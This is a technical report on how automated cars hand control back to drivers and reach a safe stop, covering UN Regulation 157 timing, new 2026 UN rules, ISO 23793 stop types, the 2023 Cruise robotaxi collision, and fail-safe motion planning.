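
For a planned event, a simple calculation gives the distance at which the car has to issue the request. If the car keeps a constant speed v for a waiting time T and then brakes at a constant rate a, it travels

d = v × T + v² / (2a).

With T = 10 s and a = 4 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) covers 167 m before braking and 35 m while braking, a total of 201 m (the two parts are rounded separately). At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), it covers 361 m before braking and 163 m while braking, a total of 524 m.

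| Speed at the request | Distance, braking at 4 m/s² (illustrative) | Distance, braking at 2 m/s² (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 201 m | 236 m |
| 100 km/h | 374 m | 471 m |
| 130 km/h | 524 m | 687 m |

At all three speeds, the car travels farther while waiting for the driver than while braking at 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, each extra second given to the driver adds 36 m. Gentler braking also adds distance, and since the system is designed to brake at no more than 4 m/s², 524 m is close to the shortest total distance possible if the car holds its speed for the full 10 seconds. Wet roads and errors in the car's estimate of its own position require a further margin.

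A car can shorten the distance by slowing down before the manoeuvre starts. In an illustrative case, it slows from 130 to 80 km/h at 1.5 m/s² as soon as it issues the request, holds that speed until 10 seconds have passed and then brakes at 4 m/s². It stops after about 348 m, a third less than without the early slowing. The driver still has the same 10 seconds and takes over a slower car. However, vehicles behind have to react to a car that is slowing for no visible reason, and its hazard lights need not be on yet.

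In an unplanned event, the car may not have this much road. If the sensors first detect a blocked lane 200 m ahead, a car travelling at 130 km/h would reach it in 5.5 seconds, so it cannot wait 10 seconds before braking. The Regulation requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it may operate, so the car has to brake while it is still asking the driver to take over. The 10-second rule delays the minimal risk manoeuvre but does not prevent this earlier braking.

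### Why 130 km/h requires lane changes

The original Regulation limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h. The 2022 amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. The text gives no reason for this condition, but the likely one is that stopping in the lane becomes much more dangerous as traffic speeds up.

At 60 km/h on a motorway, traffic is usually congested and drivers expect the car in front to stop, which they do not in free-flowing traffic. As an illustration, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 48 m to stop from 60 km/h and 163 m from 130 km/h. Each vehicle also has 4.7 times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed. A car that can reach the shoulder gets out of the path of that traffic.

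The lane change carries its own risks, so the Regulation sets conditions for it. The car needs sensors that cover the front, sides and rear, and it must have no failure that limits its ability to change lanes safely. Normally it must wait 3 seconds after the start of the manoeuvre, but it may move earlier if, for example, the shoulder is about to end or the change is no more critical than an ordinary one.

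The car must also avoid forcing a vehicle approaching from behind to brake too hard. In an ordinary lane change, the other vehicle must not have to decelerate at more than 3.0 m/s², and the gap between the two must be at least the distance the automated car covers in 1 second. The Regulation loosens these limits during a minimal risk manoeuvre to help get the car out of traffic. The system then aims to keep the other vehicle's deceleration to 3.7 m/s² or less, and when the car moves towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder, the minimum gap is the distance it covers in half a second.

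These limits determine how much space the car needs behind it:

gap = Δv² / (2A) + Δv × B + v × C,

where Δv is the difference in speed, A is the other vehicle's deceleration, B is the delay before it begins to brake, v is the automated car's speed and C is the minimum time gap. The Regulation allows B to be 0.4 seconds if the car's sensors have had the approaching vehicle in full view for at least a second while moving towards the lane marking. The table assumes that the other vehicle approaches at 130 km/h and the automated car holds its speed during the change.

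| Automated car's speed | Gap needed, ordinary lane change (illustrative) | Gap needed, minimal risk manoeuvre towards a slower lane (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 43 m | 27 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 43 m |
| 60 km/h | 87 m | 67 m |

The slower the car is going, the more space it needs to change lanes, so braking before there is a gap may make the change much harder. The Regulation allows the system to reduce speed before the change if this lowers the risk, and gives the example of matching the speed of traffic in the target lane. If the shoulder is two lanes away, it may be better to cross the lanes while the car is still moving with the traffic and do most of the braking afterwards.

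Because sensors have a limited range, a system that detects no vehicle in an ordinary target lane must assume that one is approaching from the edge of its rear detection range. The assumed speed is the speed limit plus 30 km/h, capped at 160 km/h. For a hard shoulder, the assumed speed is 80 km/h or the car's own speed plus 40 km/h, whichever is lower.

The 130 km/h condition concerns a car's capability and does not guarantee that every stop will end on the shoulder. There may be no shoulder or no gap in traffic, or the failure that caused the request may also have disabled the rear sensors. In these cases the car stops in its lane, which at motorway speeds remains the most worrying outcome of the sequence.

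### Level 2 cars and inattentive drivers

Level 2 driver control assistance systems follow a different regulation, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which entered into force on 22 September 2024. The driver stays responsible throughout and may receive no alert, because the system may not recognise a situation outside its limits.

The Regulation still requires the system to check for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both, and to warn a driver who appears disengaged. If the driver neither responds to the warnings nor takes the necessary action, the car must come to a complete stop.

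This stop begins for a different reason than a minimal risk manoeuvre, although the two may end in the same way when seen from outside. A Level 3 system may have reached its limits while the driver was legitimately reading, whereas a Level 2 car stops because the driver has failed to supervise a system that may be working well. The Level 2 stop therefore protects against driver inattention. It gives an attentive driver no time to regain control after a fault, so a manufacturer cannot present it as a substitute for the 10 seconds that Level 3 provides.

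UNECE also acknowledges that these monitors detect physical signs and cannot directly detect that a driver is thinking about something else. A driver can have both hands on the wheel and look straight ahead but still fail to notice a stationary lorry in front. In this case, the warnings and the automatic stop may never begin.

### British law and the Level 3 market

Under section 7 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transition period starts when the vehicle issues a transition demand and ends when the user-in-charge should have taken control. The Act does not fix the period's length in seconds, so it can vary to suit different vehicles and uses. The vehicle must continue driving itself during the period, and it must deal safely with a user who fails to respond.

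A user-in-charge generally has immunity from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, but that immunity does not continue indefinitely after a takeover request. Legal responsibility can therefore return to a person who has not yet touched the controls. Even then, the vehicle still has to handle the situation on the road.

Few car makers have offered Level 3 systems of the kind Regulation 157 covers. In 2022, Mercedes-Benz began selling one in Germany that worked at up to 60 km/h, and it later gained approval there for 95 km/h. BMW followed with a 60 km/h system in its 7 Series in 2024. Manufacturers can add or drop the option with each model update, so what a buyer can order in October 2026 may differ.

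Cars with no driver to fall back on have spread faster. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 vehicles, according to the International Energy Agency, cited in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. Regulation 157 offers little guidance for these vehicles because it deals with handing control back to someone in the driving seat. It also excludes the city streets where many of them operate.

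### The legal status of the 2026 rules

Broader rules for automated driving systems are now becoming law. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body known as WP.29, approved them on 24 June 2026. It held two votes because countries belong to two separate agreements. The votes resulted in draft UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which have different legal effects.

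| | Draft Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| Status in early October 2026 | Awaiting the end of the objection period | Established by the June vote |
| Effect | Countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals | Each country decides how to bring it into national law |

The draft Regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 Agreement object within six months of the United Nations notice of 30 July 2026. The Korea Herald gives the number of parties as 62, so it would take 13 objections to block the Regulation (illustrative). That seems unlikely, since more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and unanimously supported the rules. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not yet apply the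 Regulation, will not be bound when it enters into force.

Some news coverage gave a much earlier date. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), for example, put the framework's entry into force roughly one month away. For the draft Regulation, this conflicts with the official notice, which started the six-month period only at the end of July.

The Global Technical Regulation needed no such waiting period, but it does not bind manufacturers directly. *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that a vote in favour establishes the regulation, and that each party to the 1998 Agreement should then begin incorporating all or part of it into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so must give its reasons in writing.

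National versions may therefore differ. China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The United States is updating voluntary guidance and taking comments until at least 31 July 2027, according to a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer cannot assume that a fallback accepted in one country will be accepted in the other.

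### What the new rules leave to the manufacturer

Regulation 157 specifies much of the sequence in seconds and metres per second squared. But according to Japan's representative at a WP.29 session in March 2026, the new rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and monitoring of vehicles in use (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

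The draft Regulation also has a wider scope, covering cars, buses, lorries and certain light vehicles, and extending beyond motorway lane keeping. It divides automated driving features into ADSF-1 features, which rely on a fallback user (a person who can take over on request), and ADSF-2 features, which do not. This roughly matches the division between Levels 3 and 4, although a vehicle with an ADSF-2 feature may still have people on board who can drive.

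Both groups need a way to reach a mitigated risk condition, the new rules' name for the minimal risk condition. According to proposed guidance reported by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules set out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it should stop.

Under a correction proposed by SAE, features with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location, in compliance with traffic rules, after leaving their ODD. An earlier version of the guidance had suggested that the standard might be lower for features without a fallback user. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the correction.

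There is a good case for leaving the process unspecified. A shuttle bus with no steering wheel cannot follow a sequence that relies on a driver gripping one, and a fixed deceleration limit that suits a seated motorist may be too high for standing passengers. Prescribed numbers can also remain in force after the evidence no longer supports them.

When approval relies on a safety case, the authority has to judge each manufacturer's reasoning, and two authorities may judge similar designs differently. One car may also give drivers much longer to respond than another. Assessing a safety case takes more expertise than checking under Regulation 157 whether the manoeuvre started too early, which requires only a stopwatch. The weakest assumption in a safety case may also concern slow or sleeping drivers, on whom there is the least evidence.

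Several governments already want some of the missing steps written down. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the European Transport Safety Council, submitted a group of amendments to both sets of rules. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises them, the proposals would make several requirements explicit:

- An ADSF-1 feature would fall back to a mitigated risk condition if there is too little time for a safe handover or if the handover cannot be completed.
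- Warnings would combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, and would escalate if the user does not begin to re-engage within the expected time.
- Activities that the vehicle provides or enables only because the automation is active, such as films, would stop when the handover procedure starts.
- An advance notice telling the user to prepare would not count as the start of that procedure.

The first three closely resemble steps in Regulation 157 but lack its fixed times. Soon after the vote, experienced regulators already want them stated, which suggests that the June text leaves more room for interpretation than they consider safe.

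The fourth proposal affects measurements of the alert-to-takeover interval. An early notice that an exit is two minutes away gives the user time to put a magazine down, and ideally the rules would not discourage it. But if one manufacturer measures from the notice and another from the formal request, their takeover times are not comparable. A designer should record both moments and state which one the time budget starts from.

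Canada has separately proposed requiring the system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach it. This would make it harder to treat whatever stop results as the intended one. A British paper lists further open questions, including how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what the vehicle must do after reaching it.

The guidance document, which the drafters expect WP.29 to adopt in March 2027, may answer some of these questions. Changes to the rules could take longer, since the group responsible for the second phase has until January 2029 to deliver its draft proposals. Manufacturers seeking approval before then will have to justify their own choice of waiting time, braking rate and stopping place.

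## Choosing where and how a road vehicle stops

Regulation 157 lists places where a car may stop but leaves the choice between them to the system. Reaching a better place usually takes longer and requires more of the car's sensors and controls to be working, so the choice depends on the car's condition as well as the road.

ISO 23793 is the international standard for minimal risk manoeuvres in cars and other light vehicles. Its first part, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), divides these manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. The aim is to stop as safely as possible, even if this takes longer. The vehicle may break traffic rules to reduce risk, for example by stopping in a lane. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the automated system cannot return to normal driving by itself.

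### From a straight stop to a parking place

In this standard, type 1 is a straight stop, which uses only the brakes. Type 2 is an in-lane stop, in which the car also steers to stay between the lane boundaries. The first part sets requirements and tests for only these two types. The draft second part of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* series covers the shoulder stop as type 3. Older documents may number the types differently. The original proposal, BSI's *ISO/TC 204 N 4732, ISO/NP 23793-1 Intelligent transport systems*, had five types, with type 3 for a stop in an adjacent lane, type 4 for the shoulder and type 5 for a parking lane.

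A car may also be able to leave the motorway or drive on slowly to a parking place. The table compares these options with the three numbered types. Its times are illustrative. They assume that the car starts at 130 km/h, brakes at 4 m/s² when it stops on the motorway, and needs 3 seconds of waiting and 5 seconds of steering to reach a shoulder one lane away.

| Manoeuvre | What must still work | Time | Main risk on the way | Risk once stopped |
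|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | 9 s | Leaving the lane on a bend; a collision from behind | High in a fast lane |
| In-lane stop | Brakes, steering, detection of the lane and of objects ahead | 9 s | A collision from behind | High in a fast lane, lower on a slow street |
| Shoulder stop | The same, plus sensors to the side and rear and a check that the shoulder is clear | 17 s | A collision during the lane change | Usually the lowest on a motorway |
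| Leaving at an exit 2 km ahead, at 80 km/h | Nearly the whole automated driving system | 90 s | A second failure; driving slowly in fast traffic | Low if there is somewhere to stop after the exit |
| Driving to a parking place 3 km ahead, at 60 km/h | Nearly the whole automated driving system | 3 min | The same, for longer | Very low |

The straight stop needs the least equipment, but it suits only low speeds or straight roads. For example, a car that goes straight on at a bend with a radius of 1,000 m moves 0.9 m sideways within 42 m, and 0.9 m is roughly the space beside it in its lane. At 130 km/h this takes 1.2 seconds, and the car still needs about another 120 m to stop. From 30 km/h, stopping takes less than 9 m, so brakes alone may be enough for a slow shuttle.

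ISO allows a car making an in-lane stop to locate the lane boundary from a digital map, magnetic markers or a crash barrier, as well as from painted markings. A car whose camera is covered in dirt may therefore still be able to follow a bend if its designers gave it one of these alternatives.

To stop on the shoulder, a car has to cross at least one lane boundary, which regulators did not always accept. In February 2020 the car industry asked a UN working party to allow lane changes in minimal risk manoeuvres, and the United Kingdom supported the request. OICA's *ALKS* (2020) records that the working party could not agree because no rules for such lane changes existed yet.

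Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, judge that the hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop on a motorway, but that it may become unsafe as traffic changes. A shoulder may also lack space for several cars from one fleet that stop at once.

Sources disagree on whether driving on slowly counts as a minimal risk condition. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) describes a framework from 11 companies, including BMW and Intel, that counts driving with reduced capabilities as one. In its example, a motorway system designed for 130 km/h slows to 80 km/h and may later recover or stop in its lane. But the definition shared by ISO and J3016 requires the vehicle to be stopped. If slow driving counts as an end state, a car could keep going indefinitely with failing equipment, so a designer who allows slow driving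 should set a time or distance limit after which the car must stop.

### Risk while moving and risk while waiting

Karakaya adopts the usual engineering definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. For a stopping manoeuvre, the total can be written as

total risk = risk while moving + (risk per minute at the stopping place × minutes spent there).

A longer manoeuvre to a safer stopping place is worthwhile only if it adds less risk on the way than it avoids while the vehicle waits.

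The severity of a collision depends largely on how abruptly it changes the car's speed. In a method by Geisslinger and colleagues that Karakaya describes, planning software estimates this change from the masses and speeds of the two vehicles, then converts it into a probability of injury. For a stationary car struck from behind, the change in speed is

Δv = v × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂),

where v is the speed of the approaching vehicle, m₂ its mass and m₁ the mass of the stationary car. A car of equal mass that arrives at 130 km/h changes the stationary car's speed by 65 km/h. At 50 km/h the change is 25 km/h, which is one reason why a stop in a city lane is less dangerous. But a 40-tonne lorry travelling at 80 km/h changes the speed of a 2-tonne car by 76 km/h. The slowest lane of a motorway has fewer fast cars but more lorries, so it may not be the safest lane to stop in.

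The next illustrative calculation shows how failing sensors can reverse the order of the options. Suppose that the car waits for 20 minutes, and that waiting carries 10 units of risk per minute in a live motorway lane, 1 on the shoulder and 0.05 in a parking place. The movement itself carries 5, 20 and 30 units respectively.

If the sensors are failing, we assume that a further failure occurs on average every 10 minutes and makes the car lose control, with a penalty of 1,000 units. The probability of such a failure during a manoeuvre of t minutes is 1 − exp(−t/10). If the car also has no view to the side or rear, we assume that changing lanes adds another 200 units.

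| Option | Sensors working (moving + waiting) | Sensors failing | Sensors failing, no view to side or rear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane, 9 s | 5 + 200 = 205 | 220 | 220 |
| Stop on the shoulder, 17 s | 20 + 20 = 40 | 68 | 268 |
| Drive to a parking place, 3 min | 30 + 1 = 31 | 290 | 490 |

When the sensors work, the parking place is slightly better than the shoulder. Once they start to fail, the shoulder is the best choice and the parking place the worst, because there is a 26% chance of a second failure during the three-minute drive there. If the car cannot check for traffic beside and behind it, stopping early in the lane is least risky, although a motorway lane is still a bad place to wait.

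Nobody has measured most of the quantities in this calculation. Kröger and Brettin compare similar options for motorways without assigning values, and warn that realistic risk figures could change how the options rank. A manufacturer would need at least the rate at which vehicles strike stationary cars on each type of road, and the rate at which its own degraded system fails again. Even without these rates, the calculation helps identify which assumption decides the result.

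The length of the wait is one such assumption, and it depends on the person who takes over. If the driver in the example drove away one minute after a stop in the lane, the total would fall from 205 to 15 units. The shoulder stop would then total 21, so with working sensors the stop in the lane would be slightly better. A designer should be cautious about relying on this, since the car is often stopping because the driver has not responded, and a driver who does take over has to accelerate from standstill into fast traffic. The calculation should assume a long wait unless there is good evidence that help will arrive quickly.

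The best option can also change during the manoeuvre, and ISO 23793 provides for switching from one type to another. A car heading for the shoulder could stop in its lane instead if its side sensor failed before it reached the lane marking. Once the car is halfway across, completing the lane change may be safer than stopping across two lanes.

Sometimes every available stop is too risky, for example on a fast bridge without a shoulder. Kröger and Brettin suggest that the ODD might exclude such a road, even if the system can drive on it when everything works. This would close long stretches of road to automated driving. They also consider letting the impaired car continue to a safer stopping place, which would keep these roads open but requires equipment that still works after the first failure.

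### Braking gently enough for the driver behind

When a vehicle stops in a traffic lane or leaves one to stop, the risk while it is still moving depends partly on the driver behind. As an illustration, suppose two cars are travelling at 130 km/h, 1.5 seconds apart, and the second driver begins to brake 2.5 seconds after the first car does. If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², the limit Regulation 157 sets for an ordinary minimal risk manoeuvre, the second driver must brake at about 5.1 m/s² to avoid a collision. If the first car brakes at 2 m/s², about 2.3 m/s² is enough.

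When the gap between the cars is smallest at the end, the deceleration the follower needs is

b = a / (1 − 2a(r − h) / v),

where a is the first car's deceleration, r the follower's reaction time, h the time gap between the cars and v their initial speed. With a reaction time of 4 seconds, the gap is smallest while both cars are still moving under constant braking, so those values in the table come from tracking the gap over time.

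| First car's braking | Distance and time to stop | Follower needs, reacting after 2.5 s | Follower needs, reacting after 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 163 m, 9 s | 5.14 m/s² | 9.77 m/s² |
| 3 m/s² | 217 m, 12 s | 3.60 m/s² | 5.39 m/s² |
| 2 m/s² | 326 m, 18 s | 2.25 m/s² | 2.84 m/s² |
| 2 m/s² for 4 s, then 4 m/s² | 227 m, 11 s | 3.41 m/s² | 4.76 m/s² |

Halving the deceleration adds 163 m and 9 seconds to the stop. A following driver who takes 4 seconds to react then needs only moderate braking instead of 9.77 m/s², which is about the most that tyres can provide on a dry road. On a wet road, tyres may not provide even the 5.14 m/s² that a driver who reacts faster would need behind the harder stop.

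Braking in two stages is a useful compromise. It needs only 10 m more stopping distance than constant braking at 3 m/s² and demands less of the follower in both cases. It also gives the person in the automated car a few seconds to take over before the harder braking starts.

The calculation assumes that following drivers react equally fast to gentle and hard braking. They may take longer to notice a gentle slowdown, so gentle braking could lose some of its benefit unless the car switches on its hazard lights early. The car cannot brake gently if the lane is blocked a short way ahead. A car with a rear sensor could brake harder when nobody is close behind, but a car without one should not assume that the road behind it is empty.

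### Drivers in the car and in surrounding traffic

The stop that is best in theory may provoke the driver to intervene. Karakaya, at the Technical University of Munich, showed 49 people videos of 14 manoeuvres on a three-lane motorway. They preferred changing lanes to stopping in the lane, and moving left to moving right. But when they had to choose where the car would eventually stop, they favoured the shoulder. Many participants evidently wanted to get past the problem first, whereas a minimal risk manoeuvre is meant to end the trip.

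In a second experiment, 56 people used a moving driving simulator. The car approached an obstacle and tried to stop either in its lane or on the shoulder. Nearly two-thirds of participants intervened during one of the two manoeuvres, after 6.02 seconds on average. Most of those who intervened overtook the obstacle on the left. They did not reliably notice traffic coming from behind, and four collisions followed.

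Karakaya blocked the brake and accelerator for one group and made the steering wheel hard to turn against the automation. This did not significantly reduce interventions, and dangerous events were more frequent in this group. Partly locking the controls may therefore be worse than leaving them free.

People who let the car stop were also at risk. Most then drove off and overtook the obstacle on the left, although they could have passed it on the shoulder. The four collisions among 56 people are not an estimate of the real crash rate, because participants in a simulator may accept risks they would avoid on a real motorway. Still, the experiment shows that the risk of a stop depends partly on what the driver does during and after it, which a calculation that assumes a passive occupant leaves out.

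The fourth study in the series examined which manoeuvres people driving manually near the automated car can cope with, because a stationary car becomes an obstacle for everyone behind it. Karakaya developed a method for this that measures controllability objectively instead of relying on drivers' opinions. The rear-end calculation suggests that following distance, braking rate and how soon drivers notice the car ahead slowing matter most in such a test.

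More recent work offers reasoned judgements but no measurements. Kröger and Brettin expect drivers in towns to cope better than drivers on motorways, because speeds are lower and stationary vehicles are more common. They also point out that a car that moves again after traffic has adjusted to it can confuse people nearby. This counts against stopping in a lane first and looking for a better place later, unless the car can signal clearly that it is about to move.

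### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A collision in San Francisco shows what can happen when a car misjudges what is around it and then moves to a better stopping place. The car was an empty robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed the lawyers' report with a Californian regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two investigations into one timeline. Cruise paid for both investigations and blacked out parts of Exponent's report, and Koopman advises reading them as the most favourable account of the company.

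At about 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. As they accelerated, a woman stepped onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
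|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.3 s | The robotaxi correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 s | It sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h and registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
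| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car slows |
| 8.8 s | It comes to its final stop |

The robotaxi dragged her for about 6 m at up to 12 km/h (7.7 mph). She survived with serious injuries. According to Exponent's analysis, the robotaxi would not have hit her if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane.

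The car misclassified the impact because its software inferred the point of contact from where it had tracked objects just before. By then the car's body was blocking much of the view of the pedestrian from its lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Tracking had also become intermittent, so the software placed her to the side of the car when she was in front of it and then beneath it.

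Exponent found that the car had misjudged the woman's location, which part of the car had struck her and its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Together, these errors led the car to keep moving and pull over to reach a minimal risk condition instead of making an emergency stop. Pulling over might have been reasonable after a light contact at the side.

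Other evidence contradicted this picture. A left-side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, and the software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking. It found no hardware or software fault. More redundant brakes or computers would not have helped, because the parts worked as designed and the design did not cover this situation.

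The robotaxi limited the harm by monitoring its own movement. If it had not responded to wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 30 m. A fallback manoeuvre should therefore end early under set conditions, such as unexpected resistance, even when the software cannot identify the cause.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, giving as one reason that the company had not disclosed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video without pointing out the dragging, and that poor internet connections probably kept some of them from seeing it properly. The evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Cruise stopped its driverless service and on 2 November told the federal safety regulator that it was recalling 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and the company later cut its workforce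 by 24%.

Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who may be underneath it. He also recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance. After the Cruise collision in San Francisco, operators had a video connection within 5 seconds, but the car had already begun to pull over. Koopman suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars that had previously blocked streets may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane so quickly.

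Waiting also carries risks, since the car may block an ambulance or be hit by another vehicle. Over a few seconds on a street with a 25 mph limit, these risks are small compared with the harm of driving over someone. On a motorway they are much larger, and a car that has brushed a barrier may be right to continue to the shoulder. The choice between staying still and continuing has to be based on evidence of what the car hit. If the car cannot identify the object or determine where it went, its estimate of the risk of moving is unreliable, and the safer default is to stay still until a person has looked.

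## Planning so that a safe stop is always available

After the Cruise collision, the software had a fraction of a second to choose the next movement, and it relied on a mistaken picture of the scene. Engineers can reduce such last-moment choices by having the car prepare its fallback while its sensors and controls still work. Under fail-safe planning, a car enters the next stretch of road only if it already has a checked route from the end of that stretch to a safe state. If the next check fails, the car follows the last route that passed.

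Althoff, Magdici, Pek and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed this scheme. The car checks its plans while driving because nobody can test every traffic situation beforehand. Pek, Koschi and Althoff estimate in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that ten surrounding vehicles and five lanes already allow about 10⁸² distinct situations.

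### One planning cycle

An ordinary motion planner aims for a comfortable journey and assumes that other road users will do whatever is most likely. In fail-safe planning, a second piece of software checks each proposal against everything else they could legally do. In simplified form:

```
V = remain at standstill
repeat in every cycle:
    O = all positions that other road users could legally occupy,
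        at each moment up to the planning horizon
    I = next segment proposed by the ordinary planner
    F = fail-safe trajectory from the end of I to a safe terminal state
    if F exists, and the car stays clear of O along I and then F:
        V = I followed by F
    follow V
```

V is the verified plan. The car normally never drives F, because a new V replaces the old one before segment I ends.

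To find O, the software calculates a reachable set for each road user, which contains every state (position, speed and direction) the road user could be in at a given moment:

R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) in X₀, and u(s) in U for every s from 0 to t }.

Here x is the road user's state, X₀ contains every starting state that fits the sensor readings and their possible errors, and U contains every acceleration and steering input the road user might apply. The software then adds the road user's length and width to get an area of road.

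Pek and colleagues limit this area by assuming lawful driving. In their model, cars have a maximum acceleration, do not reverse along a lane, stop accelerating at a set speed, and move only into lanes that run in the same direction. When a driver violates one of these assumptions, the software drops it for that driver and predicts a larger area.

Reachable sets grow quickly. Suppose a car ahead is travelling at 50 km/h and may either hold its speed or brake at up to 5 m/s². Its possible positions span 2.5 m after 1 second, 22 m after 3 seconds and 50 m after 5 seconds. A planner that had to avoid such areas for a whole journey could never set off, so it verifies only a short segment and the escape manoeuvre from it.

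The fail-safe trajectory has to end in a safe terminal set. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff use an invariably safe set, the set of states from which the car can remain collision-free indefinitely. Calculating the whole set is too slow, so they use two parts that are easy to compute. The first contains states where the car is far enough from the vehicle ahead to avoid it by braking, and the second contains states where it can still avoid that vehicle by swerving into a free lane.

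A car can often wait longer to swerve than to brake. In an illustrative calculation using the settings from the driving tests, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h must start braking at 4 m/s² about 28 m away, but could wait until 17 m to swerve. The swerve would need a sideways acceleration of up to 8 m/s², which makes it a bad time for a driver to take over.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that how far ahead the planner must look depends on how long the car needs to reach a safe state. Pek and Althoff used a 5-second horizon for speeds up to 54 km/h. A stop from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 9 seconds, by which time the reachable sets may cover most of the road ahead. On motorways, the trajectory can instead end while the car is still moving. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a system that checks a language model's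 driving decisions, gives the example of switching to a cruise controller that provably keeps a safe distance. The moving car has not yet reached a minimal risk condition, so it needs a further plan if the driver does not respond.

### Why the car always has a plan

The safety argument is an induction, a proof that a property holds at the start and carries over from each step to the next. Before the trip the car is standing still, and its first verified plan is to stay there. If the car has a verified plan in one cycle, it also has one in the next, because either the new check succeeds and gives it a new verified plan, or the check fails and the old plan still leads to a safe terminal state. The car therefore has a verified plan in every cycle.

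A check that takes too long is treated in the same way as one that fails: the car continues with the old plan. Slow computation therefore leads to unnecessary braking but does not break the proof. The proof does depend on several assumptions:

- The car starts in a safe state.
- The predicted areas include every position that another road user actually reaches. They may be too large but never too small.
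- The car can follow the planned trajectory closely enough, including after a disturbance such as a gust of wind.
- The terminal state really does stay safe.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) also states the first two as its assumptions, and applies the same induction to roads where parked vehicles or buildings hide part of the scene. Its planner looks for a "hopeful" plan that still has a safe fallback at the next step. If it finds none, it uses the fallback from the previous step.

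The guarantee covers only collisions that the automated car would cause. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls this property legal safety, meaning that the car causes no accident as long as everyone else follows the traffic rules. When the car brakes in its own lane, Pek and Althoff's planner ignores the vehicles behind because the law requires them to keep their distance. A verified stop can therefore involve braking too hard for a slow-reacting driver behind to match.

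Pek and Althoff also start the fail-safe trajectory as late as possible, arguing that designers usually want safety systems to intervene only at the last moment. That suits a system that guards against rare collisions, but a driver who has just received a takeover request needs an early, gentle slowdown. A designer can meet both aims by having the ordinary planner carry out a gentle minimal risk manoeuvre while the safety layer checks each segment of it and keeps a harder stop in reserve.

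### The safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules that define safe distances and how to respond when a distance becomes too short. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) observe that no car can make itself absolutely safe. For example, a car in the middle lane with others on every side cannot prevent all of them from hitting it. The paper therefore formalises what a careful driver can reasonably assume about other road users.

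For two cars in one lane, the worst case is that the front car brakes hard just as the rear car is accelerating. The minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + Aρ²/2 + (v + Aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v and u. The rear car takes a response time ρ to start braking and may accelerate at up to A until then. It afterwards brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than B.

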